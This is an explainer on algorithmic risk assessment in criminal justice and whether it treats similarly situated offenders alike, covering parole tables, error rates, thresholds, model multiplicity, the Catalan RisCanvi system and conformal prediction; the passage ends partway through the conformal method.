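# Algorithmic risk assessment in criminal justice and the equal treatment of similarly situated offenders

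## How reoffending is predicted and what "similarly situated" means

Algorithmic risk assessment in criminal justice uses statistical formulas to forecast whether a person charged with or convicted of a crime will be arrested or convicted again, or will miss a court date. Judges consult the forecasts when they set bail and choose sentences. Probation departments use them to decide how closely to supervise people, parole boards to decide whom to release early, and prisons to assign security levels. By the time The Appeal published its explainer *Risk Assessment*, soon after the First Step Act of 2018 ordered a new tool for federal prisoners, nearly every US state and the federal system had adopted some form of risk assessment.

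People generally expect such decisions to treat similarly situated people alike. Two people are similarly situated when they are alike in every respect that ought to affect the decision. People disagree about which respects those are, and much of the dispute over risk assessment is about this question.

A risk assessment tool is a formula or trained model that uses facts about a person, called predictors, to forecast an event, called the outcome. A defendant is someone not yet convicted, and an offender is someone with a conviction, though "offenders" often refers to both in the statistical literature.

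A forecast can greatly change a person's daily life on probation, which may involve home detention, GPS monitoring and unannounced visits, or just reporting once a month to an electronic kiosk. Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021), in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, describe a large urban department that began sorting offenders in 2007 with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. To learn whether low-risk offenders needed close supervision, researchers randomly assigned half of 1,559 people with a no-arrest forecast to lighter supervision. For that half, caseloads rose from about 150 offenders per officer to 400, and office visits fell from 4.5 a year to 2.4. After one year, the two halves had effectively the same rate of new arrests. The department then put everyone with a no-arrest forecast under light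 supervision and used the savings to supervise those with a forecast of arrest more closely.

The prediction of reoffending is about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) compares the study to the work of a life insurance statistician. Burgess sorted the men by 21 facts, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality, and gave each man one point for every category he belonged to whose members violated parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5 percent had violated parole, against 76 percent of those with two to four points. Points scales of this kind became common in criminal justice agencies during the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*. Sentencing judges began using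 risk tools around 2000, when looser sentencing guidelines gave them back some of their discretion, according to *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020). Machine learning models, which can take account of how predictors work in combination, came later.

### How a tool is built

Developers first choose which outcome to predict. Officials usually want to know whether a person will commit a crime, but the records contain arrests and convictions. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police arrest some people who have done nothing, so predicting arrests partly means predicting what the police will do. The choice of outcome also depends on the decision being made. Missed court dates matter to a judge setting bail but not to a parole board. Many developers, including the makers of the commercial tool COMPAS, chose a new arrest within two years. Kuchibhotla and Berk, who were preparing a possible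 replacement for the probation department's tool, used three outcomes because officials urged them to: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, and no arrest.

For past cases, Kuchibhotla and Berk used records on 102,555 people who began probation between 2009 and 2013, with two years of follow-up for each. They took 17 predictors from the usual administrative files, including age, gender, age at first arrest, time since the last arrest for violence, counts of earlier arrests and jail terms, and the current charges, but not race. The data excluded people whom judges had sent to prison instead, since they had no conduct on probation to measure. Most tools also use interview answers, about work or family for example, but the widely used Public Safety Assessment relies on records alone.

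The builders then give each predictor a weight, choosing the weights that best reproduce the outcomes of the past cases. Burgess skipped this step and counted every item equally. Skipping it can make little difference. In a 1931 study of 1,192 Minnesota cases, George Vold found that weighted and unweighted scores ranked the men in nearly the same order. Kuchibhotla and Berk used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Four of the 17 predictors accounted for about half of the model's fit: age, number of earlier jail terms, time since the last violent arrest, and age at first arrest.

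A model can fit old cases well by matching chance patterns in them, so its builders have to test it on cases it has not seen. In an early example described by Schuessler, Barkev Sanders built a parole table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, and violation rates rose steadily from the best scores to the worst. When Sanders scored 2,838 men released in the following six months, the pattern was erratic. Kuchibhotla and Berk guarded against this by splitting their cases at random, training on one half and testing on the other. A random split can expose chance patterns but not changes over time, because both halves come from the same years.

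Last, somebody sets thresholds for the model's probability or score, above which a person counts as high risk or a decision changes. Officials often see only the resulting label, which can mislead them. The federal courts' pretrial tool, for example, sorts defendants into five levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20 percent of defendants at level five face a new charge while on release, but an official who sees only the level could assume that almost all of them will offend.

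### Measuring its errors

Suppose a tool forecast whether each of 100 people would be arrested again within two years, and those two years have passed. The numbers are invented.

| | Forecast: new arrest | Forecast: no new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Had no new arrest | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that had a new arrest (40 of 100, or 40 percent). The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had predicted would have one (20 of 60, or 33 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had predicted would not have one (10 of 40, or 25 percent).

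Forecasting error is calculated by grouping people by forecast instead of by outcome. Of the 50 people forecast to be arrested, 20 were not, so the forecast was wrong for 40 percent of them. Of the 50 forecast not to be arrested, 10 were, an error of 20 percent. The same 20 people count toward both the false positive rate and the forecasting error, but the first divides them by the 60 people who were not arrested and the second by the 50 who were forecast to be. An official deciding a case knows the forecast but not the outcome, and can use forecasting error to judge how far to trust the forecast. A person who goes on to avoid arrest has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that the tool will wrongly forecast an arrest for someone like that.

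A tool is calibrated if the probabilities behind its labels match how often the outcome occurs. Among people given a 30 percent risk, for example, 30 percent have the outcome, and likewise at every other score. If the invented tool had given a 60 percent risk to everyone in the left column and a 20 percent risk to everyone in the right, it would be calibrated, since 30 of the first 50 and 10 of the second 50 had a new arrest. But calibration is a weak requirement. A tool that gave all 100 people a 40 percent risk would also be calibrated, yet it would be useless because it would not distinguish between them.

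A table's calibration can also lapse over time. Illinois drew up a new parole table in 1938 from the records of men paroled between 1925 and 1935. When Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates were consistently below the forecasts, by about 13 percent on average. Lloyd Ohlin found the same drift among 8,013 parolees and worked out a way to correct the table every year using the most recent first-year results. Without that correction, the table overstated the risk that a man paroled in 1940 would violate parole, only because parolees a few years earlier had done worse.

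### The value judgement in a threshold

The threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose officials decide that failing to foresee an arrest is five times as bad as a false alarm. For a person whose chance of arrest is *p*, a forecast of no arrest has an expected loss of 5*p*, and a forecast of arrest has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Forecasting arrest has the lower expected loss when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above one in six, or about 17 percent. If failing to foresee an arrest is only twice as bad, the threshold is one in three, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is one in two.

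The choice of ratio can change the forecasts of the invented tool, which gives scores of 20 and 60 percent. At 2 to 1, the table stays the same. At 5 to 1, even the people with a 20 percent risk are above the threshold, so the tool would forecast an arrest for all 100 people, although neither they nor the evidence has changed.

Kuchibhotla and Berk treated forecasting no arrest for someone later arrested for violence as five times worse than forecasting violence for someone with no later arrest. They adjusted the weights of the training cases until the second error was close to five times as common as the first. In the test half of the data, the tool forecast no arrest for 682 people who were later arrested for violence, and forecast violence for 3,753 people who were not arrested at all, a ratio of about 5.5 to 1. Its forecasts of no arrest were wrong 19 percent of the time, and its forecasts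 of a violent arrest were wrong 69 percent of the time. Kuchibhotla and Berk attribute much of the 69 percent to the 5-to-1 weighting. The tool is still better than none, since a forecast of violence for a probationer picked at random would be wrong 91 percent of the time.

They stress that such ratios are subjective preferences, which stakeholders have to choose before anyone trains the model, and that other stakeholders might choose differently. Two offenders with identical records can therefore receive different forecasts from the same data and method if their counties weigh the errors differently, and statistics cannot settle whether that counts as treating like people differently.

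### Treating like cases alike

The idea that like cases deserve like treatment goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the dominant view of equality from their time to Rousseau's. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a distribution is just when people's shares are proportional to their merit. He says quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He also notes that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but democrats take merit to be free status, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence.

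American constitutional law has adopted the principle. In *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court described the Equal Protection Clause as "essentially a direction that all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". A Texas city had required a special permit for a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities and then refused to grant one, although boarding houses and fraternity houses in the same zone needed no permit. The Court accepted that the residents differed from people in a boarding house, but held that the difference was irrelevant unless the home would threaten a legitimate city interest in a way that the other buildings did not. It found no reason in the record to think the home would.

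This gives a rough test of likeness, in which a difference counts if it bears on a legitimate purpose. The Court applies the test more strictly to some traits than to others. Race and national origin so seldom bear on any legitimate purpose that a law classifying people by them must serve a compelling interest. Laws that classify by sex get closer scrutiny than usual, but laws that classify by age do not. Burgess's 21 items included nationality, and Kuchibhotla and Berk's list includes age and gender.

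Congress was more specific about sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity* identifies ending unwarranted disparity as the primary goal of the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Section 3553(a)(6) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires federal judges to consider the need to avoid such disparities among "defendants with similar records who have been found guilty of similar conduct". Defendants are therefore compared by record and conduct. But the same section also directs judges to consider the need to protect the public from further crimes, and other facts, such as age, are informative about that risk. If two men aged 22 and 45 have the same record and committed the same offence, they are alike in record and conduct, but a risk tool will usually rate the younger man as more dangerous. The word "unwarranted"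 does not settle whether a longer sentence for him would be a forbidden disparity.

Problems like this one led the law professor Peter Westen to argue, in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982), that the principle of treating like people alike has no content of its own. Burton sets out the steps of the argument in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982). If the principle covers only people who are alike in every respect, it applies to nobody, because no two people are. If being alike in some respect is enough, it demands the same treatment for everybody, since any two people have something in common. It must therefore mean people who are alike in the respects that morally matter, and only a further standard can identify those. But that standard already determines how to treat each person, so appealing to equality adds nothing. Applied to risk assessment, the argument would be that "treat similarly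 situated offenders alike" gives no guidance until someone has said which facts count, and is superfluous afterwards.

Burton replies that rules, like the principle of equality, cannot settle cases by themselves. To decide whether burning or hanging an effigy of a governor is constitutionally protected speech, a judge has to ask whether the act resembles things that the rule clearly covers. Similarly, someone had to decide which arrests were enough like the clear cases to count towards a predictor such as "prior violent arrests". Burton's argument is a fair objection to Westen's confidence in rules. It shows that judgements of likeness are unavoidable, but we still need to know what should guide them.

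Waldron (1991) grants in *The Substance of Equality* that many complaints about equality are really complaints about the choice of rule. A police force that sets a minimum height applies the same rule to men and women, so the dispute is over whether height is a proper requirement. But a deeper idea of equality, equal concern for everyone a decision affects, can help to choose the rule. Waldron's example is a government with too few gas masks for everyone it governs. It might give them first to citizens, to rescue workers, or to those with the least shelter. The government can justify favouring rescue workers to a person who goes without a mask, because that person may need rescuing. Favouring the unsheltered brings the most exposed people closer to the safety that others already have. Favouring citizens offers nothing to non-citizens who face the same missiles. Equal concern therefore excludes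 that rule, but it does not decide between the other two.

Westen seems right about the bare maxim but wrong to think that nothing more lies behind it. Equal concern can rule out some ways of sorting defendants and offenders, such as one that gives no weight to the harm of holding a person needlessly. But it does not determine a single correct list of predictors or measure of error, and people now give four competing answers to what equal treatment requires. The simplest is that people with the same recorded facts should receive the same forecast. A more demanding answer is that forecasts should come with a guarantee of reliability for every sub-group of people who share the same values on the tool's predictors. Those who start from racial disparities want the tool to make mistakes equally often for Black and White people. Others reject sorting by statistical likeness altogether and hold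 that officials must judge each person as an individual.

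## The case that the same recorded facts should bring the same forecast

A fixed formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, so a risk assessment tool gives two defendants with the same age, charges and arrest record the same score, whichever courthouse they are in and whichever judge presides. Judges cannot guarantee the same consistency. As the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* points out, a defendant's demeanour and other subjective factors may sway a judge, so it is unclear how consistent judges are between courtrooms, or even between two defendants before the same judge.

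When a defendant's liberty depends on which judge hears the case, similarly situated people receive different treatment for a reason that serves no purpose of bail or sentencing. A tool that every court in a state follows removes this cause of unequal treatment, even if its forecasts are not especially accurate. Its builders also have to list every fact it uses, so a defence lawyer can at least check that demeanour is not among them.

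### How much judges differ

One judge may see more dangerous defendants than another, so different release rates alone do not show that judges are inconsistent. Researchers therefore study courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Over many cases, each judge in such a court sees about the same mix of defendants, so a large gap between two judges' release rates must come from the judges. Random assignment also helps researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, such as whether they would have missed a court date. Nobody can observe this directly, but lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have held, and the conduct of those people provides some of the missing evidence.

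In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct among White and among Black defendants. They found that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained between White and Black defendants of equal risk. If defendants with equal risk count as similarly situated, the city's judges did not treat similarly situated defendants equally.

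The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions from the same city and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The figure is a share of judges, though Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports it as the gain in accuracy from using algorithms. Rambachan's finding suggests that how well a court assesses a defendant depends partly on which judge hears the case.

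### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of judges with a model. The study used more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained a machine learning model to predict missed court dates, the legal basis for release decisions in the city's non-felony cases. The model had the case information that judges have at the hearing, but not race or ethnicity.

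Judges may have held some people for good reasons that the files do not record, so a simple comparison with the model would have been unfair to them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose conduct after release was known. They used the model to select the riskiest of these defendants for detention until the share still free matched the release rate of stricter judges. Because both groups of judges had similar cases, the researchers could then compare failures among the people left free under the model with failures among those the stricter judges had released.

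The researchers also estimated what would happen if the city ranked all defendants by predicted risk and detained those at the top. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 percent and other crime by 11.1 percent. Alternatively, the city could detain 42 percent fewer people with no rise in missed court dates. Judges had the most trouble with the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, releasing about half of them although the group missed court at 3.6 times the average rate. When the researchers required that Black and Hispanic people make up no larger a share of those in jail than of all defendants, the estimated fall in missed court dates was still 23 percent.

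These simulations assume that judges would follow the ranking. In practice judges often override a tool, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The bail study is also evidence about accuracy more than about consistency, since a court could use a poor formula and still treat identical records identically. But it indicates that New York would not have had to give up accuracy to get consistency, at least if missed court dates are the right thing to predict.

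### Similar people, similar treatment

A fixed formula guarantees equal treatment only for people whose recorded facts are exactly the same. It could rate a man of 26 with five prior arrests as low risk and a man of 27 with five prior arrests as high risk without breaking its promise. The computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a stronger condition, which also covers people who are merely similar:

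*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are any two people. The distance *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different they are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for people who should count as alike to 1 for people who are entirely unlike. The decision procedure *M* gives each person a probability of each possible result, so *Mx* might be a 70 percent chance of release and a 30 percent chance of detention. *D* measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. One way to calculate it is to add up the differences between the two people's chances of each result and halve the total. The condition is that two people's treatment may differ by no more than the people themselves do.

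Suppose that *x* is 24 and *y* is 25, that they face the same charge with the same record, and that a regulator has set the distance between them at 0.05. A court's procedure gives *x* a 70 percent chance of release and *y* a 90 percent chance. Their chances of release differ by 0.2, and so do their chances of detention. *D* is half the sum of these differences, or 0.2, which is four times the permitted difference. If the court raises *x*'s chance of release to 85 percent, *D* falls to 0.05 and the procedure passes.

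Most tools in use would fail this test because of their thresholds. If *x* falls just above the threshold and is certain to be detained, while *y* falls just below it and is certain to go free, *D* is 1, its maximum. The condition would allow that only if *x* and *y* were entirely unlike. A court could comply by using lotteries near the threshold, which many people would find strange, or by replacing the choice between jail and freedom with finely graded conditions of release.

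The condition is also easy to satisfy in a useless way, by giving everybody the same chance of release. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask for the procedure that best serves the decision-maker's goals among those that meet the condition. For the measure *D* in the example, they show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find this procedure efficiently. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists as a drawback that the condition puts little restriction on the treatment of dissimilar people, since it never requires two people to be treated differently, however unlike they are.

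The main objection is that there is no agreed measure of the distance between two people. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying one is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They hope a regulator or civil rights organisation would propose a measure that the public could debate and refine. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of job applicants who have the same work experience but different degrees, a difference that is hard to quantify. Bail raises the same difficulty, since someone would have to decide whether an extra arrest makes two defendants more different than a five-year age gap does.

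More data will not settle which offenders count as alike. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) observe in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* that people disagree about this on moral grounds, although researchers usually treat it as a technical problem of statistical adjustment. Their example is whether a juvenile record should count when courts compare two offenders. The answer depends partly on how far the law treats immaturity as reducing blame.

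*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that a panel of experts could judge the distances for only a small sample of pairs. No method that relies on a sample can guarantee the condition for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker but provable guarantee. This would save a great deal of work, but it would not resolve the disagreement. A panel that counts juvenile records would produce different distances from one that ignores them, and so a different verdict on the same tool. Westen's complaint about the principle of equality applies here too, because the formula does not settle how to choose *d*, which is the hard moral question. But using the formula does require somebody to write the answer down, where others can challenge it.

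### Many models, equally accurate

The simpler claim, that identical records receive identical forecasts, needs no measure of distance. But it assumes a particular formula, and several formulas often fit the data about equally well. Suppose the most accurate model of a certain type is wrong about a share *R* of past cases. The Rashomon set contains every model of that type whose error rate is at most *R* + ε, where ε is a small tolerance such as one percentage point. Researchers named it after the 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Model multiplicity is the existence of several such models that may disagree about the same person.

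*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no predictors. In the version below, each row stands for 25 people, and the names of the predictors are invented.

| Earlier arrest | Under 25 | What happened | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No new arrest | No arrest | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
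| No | Yes | New arrest | Arrest | Arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
| Yes | No | New arrest | Arrest | No arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| Yes | Yes | No new arrest | Arrest | No arrest | No arrest | No arrest |

Each model forecasts correctly for 75 people, and no model of this simple type does better. Any two of them give different forecasts for 50 people, and for everyone in the table, at least one of the four gives a different forecast from the others. The builder therefore can't use accuracy to choose between them.

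Marx and colleagues then looked for the same thing in real data on Florida defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to examine COMPAS. One model was only 1 percent less accurate than the best one but gave a different forecast for over 17 percent of people. Across all models within that tolerance, the choice of model affected the forecasts of 44 percent of people. They also proved a limit on this disagreement. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no forecast, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. That sum is at most 2*R* + ε, where *R* is the best model's error rate and ε is the tolerance. The limit is higher for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as reoffending.

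Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts the measures to these tools by counting the people whose estimated risk would change by at least a chosen amount. How large a change matters depends on what the forecast is used for.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied a related source of disagreement, which is that forecasts can depend on which past cases happen to be in the training data. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two models trained by the same process on different samples of cases give a person the same forecast. It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. They trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at least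 19 of the 101 models gave them a different forecast from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly, so the forecast was close to a coin toss.

Once a county has picked its model, two people with the same record get the same forecast. But a neighbouring county that picked another model, with equal justification, might forecast the opposite for both. Using one formula consistently therefore moves some of the arbitrariness from the judge's decisions to the developer's, where the defendant is less likely to notice it.

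A widely used formula also applies the same choice in every case. Jain and Suriyakumar (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, discuss concerns about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar systems, and argue that no set of algorithms should severely limit a person's access to opportunity. They apply the idea to hiring, but it is also relevant to courts. A defendant who gets a harsh judge may get a milder one next time, but a defendant whose risk is misjudged under a statewide formula will face the same mistake at every hearing until the recorded facts change.

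### RisCanvi in Catalonia

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines how much the choice of model matters in a working system, RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 predictors to classify prisoners as low, medium or high risk. Twenty are static, such as the age at which a person's criminal activity began. The other 23, such as education, are dynamic and can improve during a sentence. Staff consider the result when they advise on parole and prison conditions and when they design rehabilitation programmes.

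The outcome is a return to prison, within five years of release, to serve a sentence for a new crime. This is hard to establish because Catalan courts can be slow, and some people go back to prison for crimes they committed before their first term. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a computer program, which labelled 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's own training data. They tested their models on the 1,881 people who left prison in 2019, of whom 29 percent returned.

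The new models are simple points scales. Singh and Castillo allowed no negative weights, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score. They searched for models that were within one percentage point of the best they had found and whose error rates differed least by age, sex and nationality. Ten rounds of searching produced 78 models.

To measure disagreement, they borrowed self-consistency from Cooper and colleagues and applied it to these 78 models: for each person, they took every possible pair of models and calculated the share of pairs that agreed. They also proved how low the average could go. If there are *K* models and *r* of them are wrong about a person, then each wrong model disagrees with each right one, which makes *r*(*K* − *r*) disagreeing pairs. With an average error rate of *L*, the average number of wrong models per person is μ = *KL*. Writing δ for the fractional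 part of μ, average self-consistency must be at least

1 − [μ(*K* − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

If ten models are each wrong about 30 percent of people, μ is 3 and δ is 0, so the bound is 1 − 21/45, or about 53 percent. Agreement is this low when the errors are spread evenly, with exactly three of the ten models wrong about each person. If all ten models are wrong about the same people, agreement is 100 percent. For 78 models that are wrong 35 percent of the time, close to the error rate of Singh and Castillo's initial models on the test cases, the bound is about 54 percent.

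The actual figure was 91 percent. All 78 models gave the same forecast for nearly 70 percent of people, although they weighted the predictors quite differently. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the threshold.

This is much less arbitrary than the COMPAS results, but the studies measured different things. Marx and colleagues searched for any model that could change a person's forecast, and Cooper and colleagues varied the training data. Singh and Castillo counted disagreements only among the models they found, so another model might still reverse the forecast of someone who gets the same forecast from all 78. They suggest that their extra requirements, on the direction of the weights and on group differences, may also have narrowed the range of models. Even so, the forecasts for about three people in ten, or about 560 people in a single year of releases, depended on which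 of the 78 models was used.

### Giving each person the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose to resolve these disagreements in the prisoner's favour. Under their lowest-risk policy, each person receives the lowest score that any of the models gives, so a person is forecast to return only if all the models agree. They appeal to the legal principle of *favor rei*, that doubt should benefit the accused. Prisoners usually cannot see the formula, much less discover that an equally good one would have given them a lower score. The policy automatically gives them the lower score that a successful appeal would have won.

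The table compares the policy with RisCanvi, with the initial points scales, and with CatBoost, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement. The last two columns give the largest gap in error rates between any two groups, in percentage points.

| Tested on 2019 releases | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap, false positives | Largest gap, false negatives |
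|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| CatBoost | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Initial points scales | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest-risk policy | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 | 5.9 |

Compared with the initial points scales, the policy would have spared about 200 people a false forecast of return but missed about 75 more people who did return. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed return is than a false forecast, a value judgement that every threshold involves. The policy is better if a missed return is twice as bad, but worse if it is five times as bad, the ratio that Kuchibhotla and Berk used for violent crime. The break-even ratio is a little over two and a half.

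Part of the improvement may have little to do with multiplicity. For people released between 2015 and 2018, the training data included only those who had returned to prison, because the five years had not yet passed for the others, so about 55 percent of the training cases were returns, compared with 29 percent of the test cases. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this helps explain why the most lenient forecasts did so well. A single model with a higher threshold might have produced some of the same benefit.

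They also note that the policy assesses different people with different models. The policy is still consistent, even if this sounds like unequal treatment, because taking the lowest of 78 scores is a fixed rule and two people with the same recorded facts receive the same result. The number of models is more awkward, because adding one can lower a person's score but never raise it. An agency that searches for models longer will therefore be more lenient, and somebody has to decide when to stop.

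### Consistent and wrong

Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. RisCanvi gives the same score to any two prisoners with the same 43 facts, but in Singh and Castillo's test it failed to identify 84 percent of the people who returned to prison. Agreement among models does not guarantee accuracy either. Cooper and colleagues point out that models can all give the same prediction about a person and all be wrong.

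The errors may also be concentrated among particular kinds of people. Suppose a tool forecasts a new arrest for every man aged 26 with five prior arrests, and this identical forecast is wrong for the 80 percent of them who are never arrested again. Judges who disagreed with one another would at least have released some of these men. To protect such a group, a tool would need a guarantee of how often its forecasts are right for people with exactly those predictor values.

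## The case for a reliability guarantee for offenders who share the same predictor values

The example of men aged 26 with five prior arrests comes from Kuchibhotla and Berk, whose probation study appeared in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2023. They argue that forecasts should come with a reliability guarantee for each such sub-group, because this helps a department treat "similarly situated" offenders similarly.

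The same forecast can be much more reliable for one sub-group than for another. A forecast of no arrest might be right for 90 percent of women aged 50 with one prior arrest but only 45 percent of men aged 26 with five. An official who sees only the words "no arrest" will rely on both forecasts equally. A guarantee for each sub-group would set a minimum reliability that both forecasts must meet.

Conduct on probation is hard to predict, so a tool that always names a single outcome could seldom meet such a guarantee. Kuchibhotla and Berk therefore use prediction sets, which may list several outcomes. One person's set might contain only "no arrest", while another's might also include "nonviolent arrest". Coverage is the share of people whose set contains the actual outcome.

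### Two guarantees

The weaker promise, an average guarantee, is about all future cases taken together:

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

Here *X* stands for a person's predictor values, *C*(*X*) for the prediction set the tool gives to people with those values, and *Y* for what the person goes on to do. The number α is the share of wrong sets that officials will tolerate. If α is 0.3, the set will contain the true outcome for about 70 or more of every 100 future offenders. The 100 can be any mix of ages, sexes and records.

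The sub-group guarantee makes the same promise to every combination of predictor values:

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α for every *x*

The vertical bar restricts the calculation to people whose predictor values are *x*. If *x* is (26, male, 5), the set has to contain the true outcome for at least about 70 of every 100 men aged 26 with five prior arrests. The same has to hold for every other combination, such as women aged 40 with no prior arrests. A tool whose sets contain the true outcome for 95 percent of one half of the caseload and 45 percent of the other half would meet the average guarantee but not this one.

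Neither formula guarantees anything about a single offender, as Kuchibhotla and Berk acknowledge. If the guarantee holds for 70 of 100 such men, nobody can tell in advance which 70. The sets have to be small as well as reliable, because a tool that listed all three outcomes for everyone would have perfect coverage in every sub-group but would give officials no useful information.

Kuchibhotla and Berk cite a proof that no method can, in general, provide the sub-group guarantee from a limited number of cases. They aim instead for an average guarantee that holds with any number of cases, and for sets that come closer to the sub-group guarantee as the number of cases grows.

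### What depends on the forecast

The randomised trial behind the department's policy of light supervision took place in Philadelphia in 2007 and 2008. *The APPD Randomized Controlled Trial in Low Risk Supervision* (Ahlman and Kurtz, 2008), the department's own evaluation, found that 15.4 percent of people under light supervision were arrested again within the year, against 14.5 percent of those under standard supervision, a difference that chance could easily explain. Eight people in the light group and 13 in the standard group were arrested for a serious offence. Officers issued warrants for absconding for 7.6 percent of the light group and 11.7 percent of the standard group.

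According to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, a US Justice Department profile of the trial, "low risk" meant a forecast of no charge for a serious crime, such as murder, robbery or a sex offence, within two years. Kuchibhotla and Berk instead describe the people in the trial as having a forecast of no arrest at all. Because the forecasts covered only serious charges, an arrest rate of 15 percent is not evidence that they failed. About 18 percent of the people assigned to light supervision never received it. The researchers still counted them in the light group, which keeps the comparison fair but could hide a small effect.

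The trial did not test whether close supervision helps people with a high-risk forecast. If it does not, a mistaken forecast of violence can subject someone to home detention and unannounced visits without making the public safer. Close supervision may even do harm. *Does Reducing Supervision for Low-risk Probationers Jeopardize Community Safety?* reports that low-risk people on regular caseloads were more likely to have their probation revoked than those on a low-risk caseload.

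### How often each forecast is wrong

Before turning to prediction sets, Kuchibhotla and Berk measured the errors of ordinary forecasts, which give only the outcome with the highest estimated probability. The result, called a confusion table, covers the 51,277 people in the test half of the data.

| What happened | Forecast: no arrest | Forecast: nonviolent arrest | Forecast: violent arrest | Total |
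|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 18,661 | 8,120 | 3,753 | 30,534 |
| Nonviolent arrest | 3,617 | 10,274 | 2,410 | 16,301 |
| Violent arrest | 682 | 1,009 | 2,751 | 4,442 |
| Total | 22,960 | 19,403 | 8,914 | 51,277 |
| Forecasting error | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.69 | |

The forecasts were right for 62 percent of people, close to the 60 percent that the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs reported for Philadelphia's models in 2012. But reliability varied greatly with the forecast, as the bottom row shows.

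Even these three figures are averages over very different people. Kuchibhotla and Berk give the example of an offender with estimated probabilities of 45 percent for no arrest, 42 percent for a nonviolent arrest and 13 percent for a violent one. The forecast is "no arrest", although the first two probabilities are nearly equal. Someone with an estimated 70 percent chance of no arrest would get the same forecast, and the table gives both people an error rate of 19 percent.

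### Nested conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide how many outcomes to include in a prediction set. Kuchibhotla and Berk took their version from *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019). The method is called "nested" because a person's lower-coverage set always fits inside their higher-coverage set.

They trained the model on half of the cases, then used it to estimate the probability of each of the three outcomes for every person in the other half.

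The next step gives each outcome a score, which is its own probability plus the probabilities of all less likely outcomes. If someone's estimated probabilities are 0.43 for no arrest, 0.35 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.22 for a violent arrest, the scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.22, respectively.

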